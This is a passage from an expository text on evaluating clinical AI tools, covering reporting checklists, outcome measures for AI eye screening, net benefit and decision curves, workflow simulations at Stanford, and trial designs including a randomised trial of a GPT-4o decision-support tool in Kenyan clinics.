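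|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support in live care |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Protocols, written before a trial begins |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Reports of completed randomised trials |

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend older checklists for trials of any treatment. Among other things, researchers must state which version of the software they used, how they handled poor-quality inputs, and how the output contributed to decisions. DECIDE-AI puts more weight on how clinicians used the system and what went wrong, because a team can still fix problems before a large trial. CHEERS-AI is the counterpart for economic evaluations.

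A trial could satisfy every item of CONSORT-AI even if sensitivity was its only outcome or the software harmed patients. Compliance helps readers find out what happened, and readers who have both the protocol and the report can check whether the researchers changed their main outcome.

Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, wants protocols to go further and commit researchers to action. For instance, a protocol should specify whether the team will modify the software, restrict its use or withdraw it if it performs worse for one group of patients. Sullivan also wants sites to document their referral capacity before they enrol anyone, and trial budgets to show who pays for confirmatory examinations and treatment.

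### Outcomes for an eye-screening service

Suppose a region's primary care clinics start photographing the eyes of people with diabetes and reading the pictures on the spot with software. In the comparator pathway, patients book an eye examination elsewhere. The time windows below are examples and would depend on how urgent the disease is.

| Measure | Denominator | Data source | Time window | Who bears the effect |
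|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone with diabetes who is due for screening | Diabetes register matched to screening records | 12 months | Eligible patients, including those who never come |
| Unusable photographs | Everyone photographed | Software log | Same day | Patients who must travel for another test; the eye clinic |
| Missed referable disease | Screened people who have referable disease | Expert grading of all photographs, or of a random sample that includes negative results | At screening | Patients with false reassurance |
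| False-positive referrals | Screened people without referable disease | Eye clinic findings | 6 months | Patients who lose time and pay; specialists |
| Follow-up completion | Everyone referred | Eye clinic attendance records | 90 days | Patients |
| Treatment received | Everyone due for screening | Treatment records | 12 months | Patients who need treatment |
| Vision loss | Everyone due for screening | Sight tests and registers of sight loss | 3 to 5 years | Patients and their families |
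| Other eye disease missed | Everyone the software cleared | Specialist examination of a sample | 12 months | Patients with glaucoma or other conditions |
| Waiting time at the eye clinic | Everyone referred there for any reason | Appointment system | Monthly, before and after launch | Patients outside the screening service |
| Cost | Everyone due for screening | Invoices, staff time, patient survey | 12 months | The health service; patients who pay for travel |
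| Service still running | Clinics that started | Clinic records | 24 months | Future patients |

The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that in the comparator pathway, 300 of every 1,000 eligible people are examined, 30 are referred and 24 of those attend. With AI, 800 are screened, 80 are referred and 40 attend. Follow-up completion falls from 80% to 50%, but the number of people who see a specialist rises from 24 to 40 per 1,000. If referrals are equally accurate in both pathways, reporting only the completion rate would make the better service look worse. This is why the table counts treatment and vision loss among everyone due for screening. Every rate in the table should also be broken down by patient group, because an average can improve while some patients fall further behind.

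Sullivan points out that a doctor checking for diabetic retinopathy may also notice other conditions, such as papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve that can indicate dangerous pressure in the skull. Software that detects only retinopathy will not report them. If AI replaces a full examination, the evaluation should include these missed findings. They matter less for patients who previously had no examination.

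An evaluator who used only one of the frameworks would probably leave out part of the table:

| Framework | Outcomes at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fryback and Thornbury | Reach, follow-up completion, whether the service lasts | The levels begin with a patient who has had an image taken |
| Donabedian (1966) | Reach, cost, other patients' waiting times | The paper concerns the care a doctor gives to a patient |
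| RE-AIM | Missed disease and false alarms as separate figures | A single heading covers all effects on participants |
| NASSS | Every outcome, as a measured result | The framework explains success or failure in spreading |
| MAS-AI | Reach, whether the service lasts | Neither has a domain of its own |
| NICE | Follow-up completion, patients' travel costs and lost pay | Effectiveness evidence may stop at accuracy or time to diagnosis, and the budget analysis covers NHS and social care costs |

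Evaluators can add measures to any of the frameworks. The categories in Donabedian and MAS-AI are broad enough to hold nearly everything in the table, but evaluators have to think of each measure themselves. It is safer to list outcomes from the care pathway first and then use the frameworks to check for missing ones.

### When a process measure is enough

Most researchers stop well before patients' health. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads images taken in places such as primary care clinics, emergency departments and mobile units. The studies covered about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. The reviewers graded each by the highest level of impact it had measured:

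| Highest level measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 3 |
| Process, such as workflow or time to diagnosis | 13 |
| Clinical actions based on the AI's recommendation | 4 |
| Patient health outcomes | 0 |
| Effects on the health system or population | 0 |

Both studies of retinal photographs used only process measures. One included 30,405 people in the UK's screening programme, where the reviewers argue that researchers could feasibly have tracked outcomes.

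Even the "process" grade is generous in places. Several of the time measurements are software run times (35.6 seconds in the smaller retinal study), which reveal little about how long patients waited for care. The grading is also inconsistent, because three studies that documented referrals are graded at the process level, while one with no reported referrals is graded a level higher.

Wadie and colleagues may also have missed relevant studies, because they did not search trial registries or check reference lists. Their 20 studies do not include the IDx-DR trial or the large Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, both of which tested software on retinal photographs in primary care. A trial that measured health could also be missing, so the count of zero applies only to these 20 studies. It does agree with the very low count that Abulibdeh and colleagues reached by a different method.

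Researchers disagree about how much it matters to measure patient outcomes. Wadie and colleagues want trials that randomise whole sites and use patient outcomes as the main endpoint. Sullivan argues that a higher screening rate is an incomplete measure of benefit, because a service can detect more disease while leaving more people untreated. NICE is more permissive and accepts studies of accuracy or time to diagnosis for diagnostic software, but it warns that accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical usefulness. A company may need to link its results to existing studies of what happens to patients after a diagnosis, which can be studies of other technologies.

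The practical case for process measures is strong. Suppose 10% of people due for screening have disease that needs treatment. Of those with disease, 10% lose substantial vision within three years if untreated, and treatment halves that to 5%. If an AI-enabled pathway raises the share of people with disease who get treated from 30% to 60%, then for every 1,000 people due for screening, 30 more get treatment and 1.5 fewer lose substantial vision within three years.

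A trial would need about 1,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in treatment, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 107,000 participants and three years of follow-up to detect the difference in vision loss. Randomising clinics instead of individuals would raise both numbers. Few health systems will run a trial that large for each new product, and the software would have changed before the trial finished.

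We can draw conclusions about health from the smaller trial only because the example assumes that treatment works. An evaluator can therefore rely on a process measure when good evidence already links that process to better health in patients like those in the new pathway. Such evidence exists for advanced diabetic retinopathy. In the 1970s, the US Diabetic Retinopathy Study treated one randomly chosen eye of each patient with a laser and left the other untreated. The treatment cut the risk of severe vision loss by more than half.

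The link is weaker for earlier disease. Maturi and colleagues (2023) gave patients with moderate to severe retinopathy, but no sight-threatening complications, either preventive injections into the eye or sham injections. After four years, 34% of treated eyes had developed the complications the trial tracked, compared with 57% of eyes given sham injections. Average vision was about the same in both groups, so counting these injections as saved sight would have been wrong, at least over four years.

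Many programmes refer patients at a moderate stage of retinopathy, which specialists usually monitor without treating. Follow-up completion among everyone with referable disease is therefore a poor proxy for sight saved. Treatment of advanced disease is a better proxy. Evaluators who can only measure attendance should at least report the severity of disease among those who attended.

Even a well-established link between treatment and health outcomes accounts only for the benefit that comes from the treatment. The extra referrals could delay care for patients with glaucoma, and a rise in the number of laser treatments would not show that harm. The outcome table therefore includes other eye disease and waiting times, which should be measured even in a trial whose main outcome is treatment.

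A hospital alert is harder to judge by process measures alone. Staff may respond to the same warning with antibiotics, fluids, a scan or just another look at the patient, so responding to it has no single known effect on survival. Unless the alert triggers a specific treatment that trials have shown to work better when given earlier, the evaluation has to count deaths, organ failure or other outcomes that patients experience.

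## Estimating benefit before deployment when staff are limited

A hospital can estimate whether a prediction model is worth deploying before it affects anyone's care. Multiplying through the steps of the care pathway gives the number of people who would benefit, but it does not weigh them against the people flagged wrongly, and it assumes unlimited staff time. Net benefit weighs the two groups against each other, and workflow simulations account for limits on staff time.

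### Net benefit

Net benefit combines true and false positives in one number:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients assessed, and p is the lowest risk at which a clinician or patient would choose to act. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) suggest finding p by asking doctors how many patients, at most, they would biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, p is 10%. The doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy counts one-ninth (0.1 ÷ 0.9) as much as finding a cancer.

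Treating p as a break-even point gives the same weight. At a risk of p, the expected gain from acting (p × benefit) equals the expected loss ((1 − p) × harm), so harm divided by benefit is p/(1 − p). A phone call does little harm, so p is low and false positives barely count. Surgery has a higher p, so false positives count for much more.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients and flags the 150 whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Forty of them are true positives and 110 are false positives. With the threshold p at 10%, net benefit is 0.040 − 0.110 × 1/9, or 0.028. This is equivalent to finding 28 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives.

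Choosing p already involves a judgement about how well the treatment works. If the treatment doesn't work, acting doesn't make sense at any level of risk, and a positive net benefit only reflects the optimism of whoever chose p.

### Decision curves

Clinicians and patients disagree about p, so Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values. The resulting decision curve also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one, which is always zero. In the example, suppose 60 of the 1,000 patients have the condition. At each value of p, the model flags the patients whose predicted risk is at least p:

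| p | Patients flagged | True positives | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 58 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 300 | 50 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 150 | 40 | 0.028 | −0.044 |
| 20% | 70 | 26 | 0.015 | −0.175 |

The model is the best choice at all four values of p, but at 2% it is only slightly better than acting on everyone, and a hospital might reasonably do without it. Above 6%, the share of patients who have the condition, acting on everyone does more harm than good. If the model's curve fell below that of an alternative at some value of p, anyone who held that value would do better with the alternative. In a later paper, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue that the plots are easier to read with the vertical axis labelled "benefit" and the horizontal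 axis "preference".

A decision curve is useful only if the model is well calibrated, because a model that overestimates risk will flag people whose actual risk is below the chosen threshold p. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) therefore puts checking clinical usefulness third, after checking how well the model separates people with and without the disease and how well it is calibrated.

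Acting on no one is also rarely current practice. If doctors already find 15 of the 40 true positives without the model, it adds less than 0.028, so the hospital should also plot a curve for how it currently chooses patients.

### When staff can see only some of the flagged patients

An ordinary decision curve assumes that staff act on everyone the model flags. Suppose they have time for only 50 of the 150:

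| Patients seen | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 flagged | 40 | 110 | 0.028 |
| The 50 with the highest risk | 20 | 30 | 0.017 |
| 50 of the 150 at random | about 13 | about 37 | 0.009 |

The model is the same in every row. Sorting the list by risk nearly doubles the benefit compared with picking at random, and takes no extra staff time. A hospital can end up with the same benefit as picking at random if alerts go out one at a time and staff handle them in the order patients arrive.

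The table also helps with hiring decisions. Seeing the other 100 flagged patients would add 0.011, so each of them would add, on average, a third as much as each of the first 50.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give formulas for this "realized net benefit". In their example, a model recommends patients for intensive care, and much of its benefit can disappear when only three beds are available. A hospital can recover some of that benefit by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients, but false positives then carry a heavier penalty.

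### Conversations about end-of-life care at Stanford

*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of analysis to a real proposal at Stanford. The hospital wanted to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the care patients would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, to more of its seriously ill patients. A model would estimate each new patient's risk of dying within 12 months, and doctors would offer the conversation to those at high risk. The paper estimated how much of the potential benefit would remain given the staff time available in an ordinary working week.

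The researchers trained the model on 97,683 past admissions. A palliative care nurse then reviewed the charts of newly admitted patients without seeing the model's output, and recorded whether it would be surprising if the patient died within a year. The nurse answered no for 29.2% of the 178 patients in the analysis, and the researchers counted those patients as suitable for the conversation. The model's AUC was 0.86 when measured against the nurse's answers.

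Next they put a value on each type of result, using health spending in the six months after discharge:

| | Conversation takes place | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable patient | $28,613 | $37,085 |
| Unsuitable patient | $14,970 | $11,646 |

A conversation with a suitable patient saves $8,472, and one with an unsuitable patient costs $3,324. These figures imply a p of 28%, because 3,324 ÷ (3,324 + 8,472) is 0.28. They also imply average spending of about $19,070 per patient if nobody has the conversation and about $18,950 if everybody does. The researchers' average was $17,701 in the best case, where every patient the model flags has the conversation.

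To see how far short of the best case the hospital would fall, they simulated 5,000 days. Each day had a realistic number of admissions (9.4 on average), drawn at random from the 178 patients. The researchers then added obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of best-case benefit kept |
|---|---|
| 30% of suitable patients decline or cannot take part | just under 75% |
| Staff have time for one conversation a day | just under 50% |
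| A conversation takes two days to complete, on average | about 75% |
| A conversation takes four days to complete, on average | 62.5% |
| 10% decline, three conversations a day, two days each | about 66% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients reached after discharge | 76% |
| The same, with all of the missed patients reached after discharge | 90.5% |

Completion time matters because 57% of hospital stays last three days or less, so patients go home before staff and family can meet. An outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients produced more benefit than adding one inpatient conversation a day, whatever the starting capacity. The comparison covers only benefit, and the outpatient service might cost more to set up.

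The simulation is probably too optimistic about staff capacity. Jung and colleagues applied the daily limit only to suitable patients, so conversations with wrongly flagged patients took up no slots. Under that rule, five conversations a day achieved nearly the full benefit. When they counted every flagged patient as work in a separate analysis, a capacity of three a day fell well short of the best result. For their baseline, they also assumed that nobody would otherwise have the conversation, although Stanford doctors were already referring some patients to palliative care on their own judgement.

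Spending is also a crude measure of success, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, because the conversation is meant to give patients the care they want. They used spending because a randomised trial had measured it.

*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (Taseen and Ethier, 2021) compared four prediction models for a similar alert, for end-of-life conversations in hospital, before any of them went live. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, also a simulation, compares models that predict readmission after surgery. Some make their predictions as soon as surgery ends and others only on the day of discharge, which matters when staff can see only a few patients a day.

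### Simulating a whole workflow with APLUS

*APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) presents a reusable software library for simulating workflows. The user describes a care pathway as a series of states, such as "alert sent" or "waiting for specialist", and gives a rule or probability for each move between them. The user also specifies limited resources, such as appointments, and assigns a value to each final outcome. The software then moves simulated patients through the pathway day by day.

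The first test was screening for peripheral artery disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that can lead to amputation. Clinicians confirm it with an ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. The researchers had risk scores from three models for 4,452 patients whose diagnosis they knew. The deep learning model had an AUC of 0.96, the random forest 0.91 and the logistic regression 0.81. They simulated two workflows over 500 days, with about 35 patients a day. In one, a central team of nurses reviews the day's predictions and refers patients to a specialist. In the other, an alert appears on the doctor's screen during the visit.

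When the specialist could see two patients a day, benefit stopped rising once the nurses could follow up three a day. Beyond that point, the choice of model also made little difference, because all three models could identify enough patients to fill the specialist's day.

In the doctor-led workflow, accuracy mattered more as doctors read more of their alerts. The specialist had time for nearly everyone referred when doctors ignored most alerts, but when they read more, referrals exceeded the available appointments, so it became important to refer the right patients. The deep learning model did better than flagging everyone once doctors read more than about 40% of alerts.

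The nurse-led workflow performed better when doctors often ignored alerts, even with few nurses. However, the simulation assumed that nurses never ignore a prediction, which gives their workflow an advantage it might not have in practice.

APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* lists the inputs for the doctor-led version:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Doctor reads the alert | 80% |
| Doctor who reads it orders the test | 95% |
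| Referred patient goes on to book a specialist | 80% |
| Specialist appointments per working day | 2 |
| Longest a patient will wait before giving up | 30 days |
| Value of a year with moderate PAD, untreated | 0.85 |
| Value of a year with moderate PAD, on medication | 0.90 |
| Value of a year without PAD, on unnecessary medication | 0.95 |

A year in full health counts as 1. The values of the health states come from a published study and clinicians' advice, but the tutorial cites no source for the 95% figure or either 80% figure. It also assigns no cost to the alert or the test. The tutorial assumes that a healthy person who sees the specialist is never treated or harmed, so a false alarm does harm mainly by taking an appointment from someone else.

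### FURM assessments

Stanford's health system now requires an assessment of every AI tool that anyone proposes to deploy there. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe the process, whose name stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models. It has three stages:

1. **What and why.** The team maps the workflow, simulates its usefulness with APLUS, projects the finances over several years, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems.
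2. **How.** The team works out how to train, test and connect the model, and names the people responsible for its budget and use.
3. **Impact.** The team plans a silent run and then a live evaluation, which may be randomised, and decides what to monitor and when to update or retire the model.

A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reviews the reports. The data science team can complete about one stage of one assessment a month. This is a modest expense compared with integrating a single model into a workflow, for which Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000.

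The first six tools to complete the opening stage were:

| Tool | Patients affected per year | Projected to cover its own costs? | Advanced to implementation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for PAD | about 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | No |
| Finding major heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | No | No |
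| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | No | No |

The heart attack tool would have helped too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer tool needed full-time nurses to contact a small group of patients, though adding other cancers could have changed the result. The sepsis tool would have needed outside funding because the projected cost of missed cases was so large relative to the gains from correct warnings. Callahan and colleagues give no reason for holding back the calcium tool, which would have reached four times as many patients as the PAD tool and paid for itself.

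The ethical review identified problems that a simulation or a budget would not show. Developers of the PAD tool wanted to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who are not white men, but most of the people it would screen were white. The billing tool might increase what patients pay. The cancer model was trained on data from people who went to the emergency department, so it might direct help towards those already more inclined to seek care. In the PAD assessment, however, the reviewers interviewed only the project's design leads, although the method also calls for the views of patients and clinicians.

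The PAD projection shows how financial sustainability can conflict with benefit to patients. A significant part of the projected margin came from testing people without the disease. These false positives lower net benefit but bring the hospital money, and the assessors warned that insurers might object. They also found that profit would rise if the model flagged more people. A hospital should therefore choose the threshold on clinical grounds before it looks at the financial projection.

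A PAD diagnosis can take up to a year to appear in the records, which is too long to wait before noticing a fault. For monitoring, the team therefore planned to track earlier steps every month, such as how many patients staff contacted and how many completed the test. It also planned to randomise patients to outreach or no outreach and compare new diagnoses over 12 months, with deaths and quality of life as secondary outcomes.

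### From forecast to live use

The PAD tool went live on 15 May 2025, according to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025). The live workflow differs from both simulated ones. After the model flags a patient, the clinic asks about symptoms through the patient portal or at the start of a visit, and notifies the doctor only if they have any.

That extra question makes the earlier forecast hard to apply. According to the APLUS tutorial, about half of people with PAD have no symptoms, so the question could screen them out. The benefit may fall by less than half, because there is little evidence for giving antiplatelet drugs to people without symptoms, according to the Stanford assessment, and the question leaves more appointments for people with symptoms. Someone would need to rerun the simulation to estimate the net effect. Stanford's announcement reports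 no patient results.

A trial listed by UC San Diego could show whether an alert of this kind changes care. The other sites are Stanford and the San Diego veterans' health system. The trial sends the alert to the treating clinician, and its main outcome is the rate of new PAD diagnoses. More testing almost always produces more diagnoses, so the secondary outcomes, which include new prescriptions and referrals for exercise therapy, are better measures of benefit.

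Other researchers have adopted the APLUS approach. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study protocol on an inherited connective tissue disorder, includes an APLUS simulation of specialist availability, clinic capacity and patient follow-up. The researchers want to estimate the algorithm's value before committing significant resources to introducing it.

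### Guessed inputs and what to measure first

Neither Jung and colleagues nor Callahan and colleagues compare a forecast with what happened after launch, so there is little evidence on how accurate these forecasts are. Many of the inputs are guesses about behaviour. In the PAD simulation, 61 of every 100 flagged patients who need a specialist would book an appointment (80% × 95% × 80%). But the tutorial also cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors acted on only 4%, the figure would be 3 in 100.

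Small errors in the values can matter as much. Jung and colleagues raised and lowered each of their four spending figures by 10%, and average spending under the best policy ranged from $15,800 to $19,300. This range is of little help to a hospital deciding whether to deploy, because that decision depends on the differences between the figures. If spending on suitable patients who have the conversation is 10% higher than estimated, and spending on those who don't is 10% lower, the saving per conversation falls from $8,472 to about $1,900. Errors in opposite directions are unlikely, since both figures come from the same trial, but a forecast based on a small difference between two large numbers can be very sensitive to small errors in either one.

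A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs, if changed, could reverse the decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, staff contact the 50 at highest risk. If 60% of those contacted go through with the action, and the rest use up a slot but are neither helped nor harmed, net benefit is 10 per 1,000 patients. The hospital has decided that the tool is worth its running costs only if net benefit is at least 7 per 1,000.

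| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Net benefit per 1,000 across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted patients who go through with the action | 60% | 30% to 90% | 5.0 to 15.0 |
| Patients staff can contact | 50 | 25 to 100 | 6.3 to 14.7 |
| True positives among the top 50 | 20 | 16 to 22 | 7.3 to 11.3 |
| p | 10% | 20% to 5% | 7.5 to 11.1 |

The second row assumes that the top 25 patients include 12 true positives and the top 100 include 32. Only the first two inputs can bring the result below 7 on their own, so a pilot should measure those first. Two changes can also bring net benefit below 7 together when neither would alone. For example, it falls to 6.1 if 50% of patients go through with the action and the top 50 contain 16 true positives. predictNMB, a package for the statistical language R, can test many such combinations by rerunning a simulation over ranges of inputs, and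 it reports the result in money.

The pilot can be small. The tool breaks even if 42% of contacted patients go through with the action. If staff contact 50 people and 30 go through with it, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 73%, all above the break-even rate. Staff should also log how many patients they contact on both busy and quiet days. Enthusiastic volunteers often run pilots, so the hospital should expect somewhat lower figures in routine use.

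A silent run can show how many of the top 50 are true positives, provided someone checks the diagnoses. Evaluators can get a range for p by asking clinicians and patients, but they have to use trials to estimate how well the treatment works.

For the PAD tool, evaluators would first measure how often doctors act on a notification and how many referred patients reach the specialist. For advance care planning, they would first measure how many conversations staff can hold in a day and how long each takes to complete. A month of logged conversations would provide both figures.

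## Choosing the comparison and the study design

Forecasts and pilots can show whether an AI tool is worth trying, but not whether patients do better with it. Finding that out requires comparing patients whose care uses the tool with similar patients in the comparator pathway. The study design determines how similar the two groups are and which errors could look like a benefit.

### Pathway against pathway

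Researchers often test medical AI by giving software and doctors the same cases and counting how many each gets right. Few hospitals have to choose between the two, since most medical AI only advises clinicians. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call such comparisons "often reductive" and point out that they can miss automation bias. A hospital also can't predict from the separate scores how accurate doctors will be when they use the software. A doctor who is right in 80% of cases, working with software that is right in 90%, might reach 95% by catching most of the software's mistakes, or stay at 80% by ignoring it.

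The comparator pathway also determines which effect a study measures. Suppose a region buys retinal cameras and AI for clinics that had neither. Comparing these clinics with current care shows whether the whole package helps, while comparing them with clinics that have the same cameras but send the photographs to human graders shows what the AI adds. If the first comparison finds a large benefit and the second finds none, the region needed the cameras but might have been able to use human graders instead of the AI.

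### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

| Design | Who gets the AI | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | A random half of patients | Clinicians apply what they learn from the AI to control patients |
| Randomise clinicians | All patients of a random half of clinicians | Colleagues share advice, or see different kinds of patient |
| Randomise clinics | Everyone at a random half of clinics | Chance differences between a small number of clinics |
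| Alternating weeks | Everyone who comes in an AI week | Effects carry over into the other weeks |
| Stepped rollout | Every clinic eventually, in random order | Other changes over time look like effects of the AI |
| Before-and-after with a control group | Clinics that chose to adopt the AI | Those clinics were already improving faster or slower |
| Before-and-after without one | Everyone after the launch | Every other change counts as an effect of the AI |

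Two studies of a tool called AI Consult illustrate many of these problems. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As they type, the record system sends their notes, without patients' names, to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell signals optional advice. A red pop-up signals a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

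Randomising individual patients usually gives the most precise answer for a given number of patients, and it is easy with software, which can hide its output in half of the visits. But clinicians may remember the AI's advice when they see the next patient, so control patients may get some of the effect of the intervention. This is called contamination. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found signs that clinicians learned from the AI in the first of the two studies. Among clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits in which the model's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks. Among colleagues who could not see them, it stayed at 45–50%. If the same clinicians had treated both groups of patients, the control patients would have benefited too, and the study would have underestimated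 the AI's benefit.

Patients in the two groups may also compete for the same appointments. If an eye clinic has 20 appointments a week and the AI moves patients in its group to the front of the queue, the control patients wait longer because of the trial. The trial then overstates the benefit of using the AI for everyone.

Randomising clinicians or clinics instead of individual patients reduces contamination but creates other problems, particularly in recruitment. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, warn that such trials often enrol patients after the clinics have learned which group they are in. A receptionist who knows that the clinic has the AI might encourage the sickest patients to take part. This bias could push the result in either direction, whereas contamination nearly always pushes it towards no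 effect. Easter, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster randomized trials of individual-level interventions were at high risk of bias*, conclude that worries about contamination are unlikely to justify randomising groups when researchers could randomise individuals.

Sample size calculations often support them. In trials of complex mental health treatments, typically about one in eight control patients got the active treatment, according to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*. If one in eight controls gets the full benefit, the measured difference shrinks by an eighth and the trial needs about 31% more patients. Randomising clinicians instead can nearly double the number needed. AI Consult is a harder case, though, because clinicians can't unlearn what they have learned from it, and the contamination would grow as the trial went on.

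If researchers randomise groups, Hemming and Taljaard advise using the smallest practical unit, since more units give more precision. Their bare minimum is eight units. Six clinics can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even the most extreme result would have a P value of 0.10. With eight clinics, there are 70 ways to form two groups of four, which allows a P value as low as about 0.03.

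### Comparing one period with another

Alternating weeks is an efficient design because each clinic serves as its own control. The Thai hospital used it, alternating between AI and trained staff to grade photographs. The design suits tools that staff can switch off without lasting effects, so it doesn't suit most tools that teach. Referrals from an AI week can also fill the specialist's appointments for the following week, and staff who know the schedule can delay patients until the week they prefer.

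A stepped rollout appeals to managers who have already decided that every clinic will get the tool. Each clinic starts using it on a randomly chosen date. Visits with AI therefore fall mostly in the later months, and the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period. Many analyses also assume that the effect is immediate and constant, but at Penda it grew over time. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month and 13% fewer in the following seven weeks.

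Before-and-after studies without a control group cost the least but provide the weakest evidence. Before it used language models, Penda built decision trees for common conditions into its record system. Within 12 months, its adherence to guidelines was over 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. But Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, and its own clinics may not have started at 40%. Hospitals also tend to buy tools after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Routine monitoring of deaths or length of stay after a launch has the same weakness. Fosset and colleagues note that it can reveal that a benefit has faded but can't show what the AI caused.

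Adding a control group helps separate a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose treatment failures fall from 30 to 22 per 1,000 patients in clinics that adopt a tool, and from 28 to 24 in clinics that don't. The estimated effect is 4 fewer failures per 1,000 rather than 8, because failures fell by 4 even without the tool. This assumes that the two sets of clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the keenest clinics adopted first. Several years of earlier data can show whether failure rates in the two sets had been changing in parallel.

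### Co-interventions and model updates

A co-intervention is a change introduced alongside the AI that may itself affect the outcome. After the first month of the Penda rollout, managers found that clinicians were often leaving red alerts unresolved. They appointed a clinician champion at each clinic, coached clinicians one to one, and told them how their handling of alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them.

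Coaching probably explains part of the larger effect after the first month, but Penda was also rewriting the tool's prompts and speeding up its responses during that month. Separating the effect of coaching from that of the software changes would take a trial in which some clinicians had the finished tool without coaching. If a health system would never launch the tool without coaching, it can reasonably test them as a package, provided it includes coaching in the cost and doesn't attribute the results to the software alone.

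Suppliers may also update a model during a study. In a before-and-after comparison, the update is one more change that could explain the result. In a randomised trial with both groups running at the same time, it doesn't bias the comparison, but the result becomes an average over several versions. A change in clinical guidelines during such a trial would also reach both groups at once, so the comparison would stay fair even if the result became harder to interpret. Fosset and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they argue that a guideline change during a trial would cause "catastrophic confounding", using the 2016 redefinition of sepsis as their example.

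Their concern about speed is more persuasive, since a trial can take years and the tested version may no longer be in use by the end. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose trials in which the system keeps learning under continuous monitoring. Such trials would test something closer to what hospitals will use, but readers would find it harder to tell which version had worked. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with a silent run for high-risk uses, which is a smaller step. Running an old and a new version silently on the same visits would show how their advice differs, but not how clinicians would respond to it.

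### The Kenyan primary care trial

The second study of AI Consult is one of the first randomised trials to test whether a language model improves patients' outcomes in ordinary primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the record system with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and about 60% had a fever or infection.

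The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event. None of the patients, callers or reviewing physicians knew who had used the AI.

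| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the AI, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. Reviewers found no serious events caused by the AI, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

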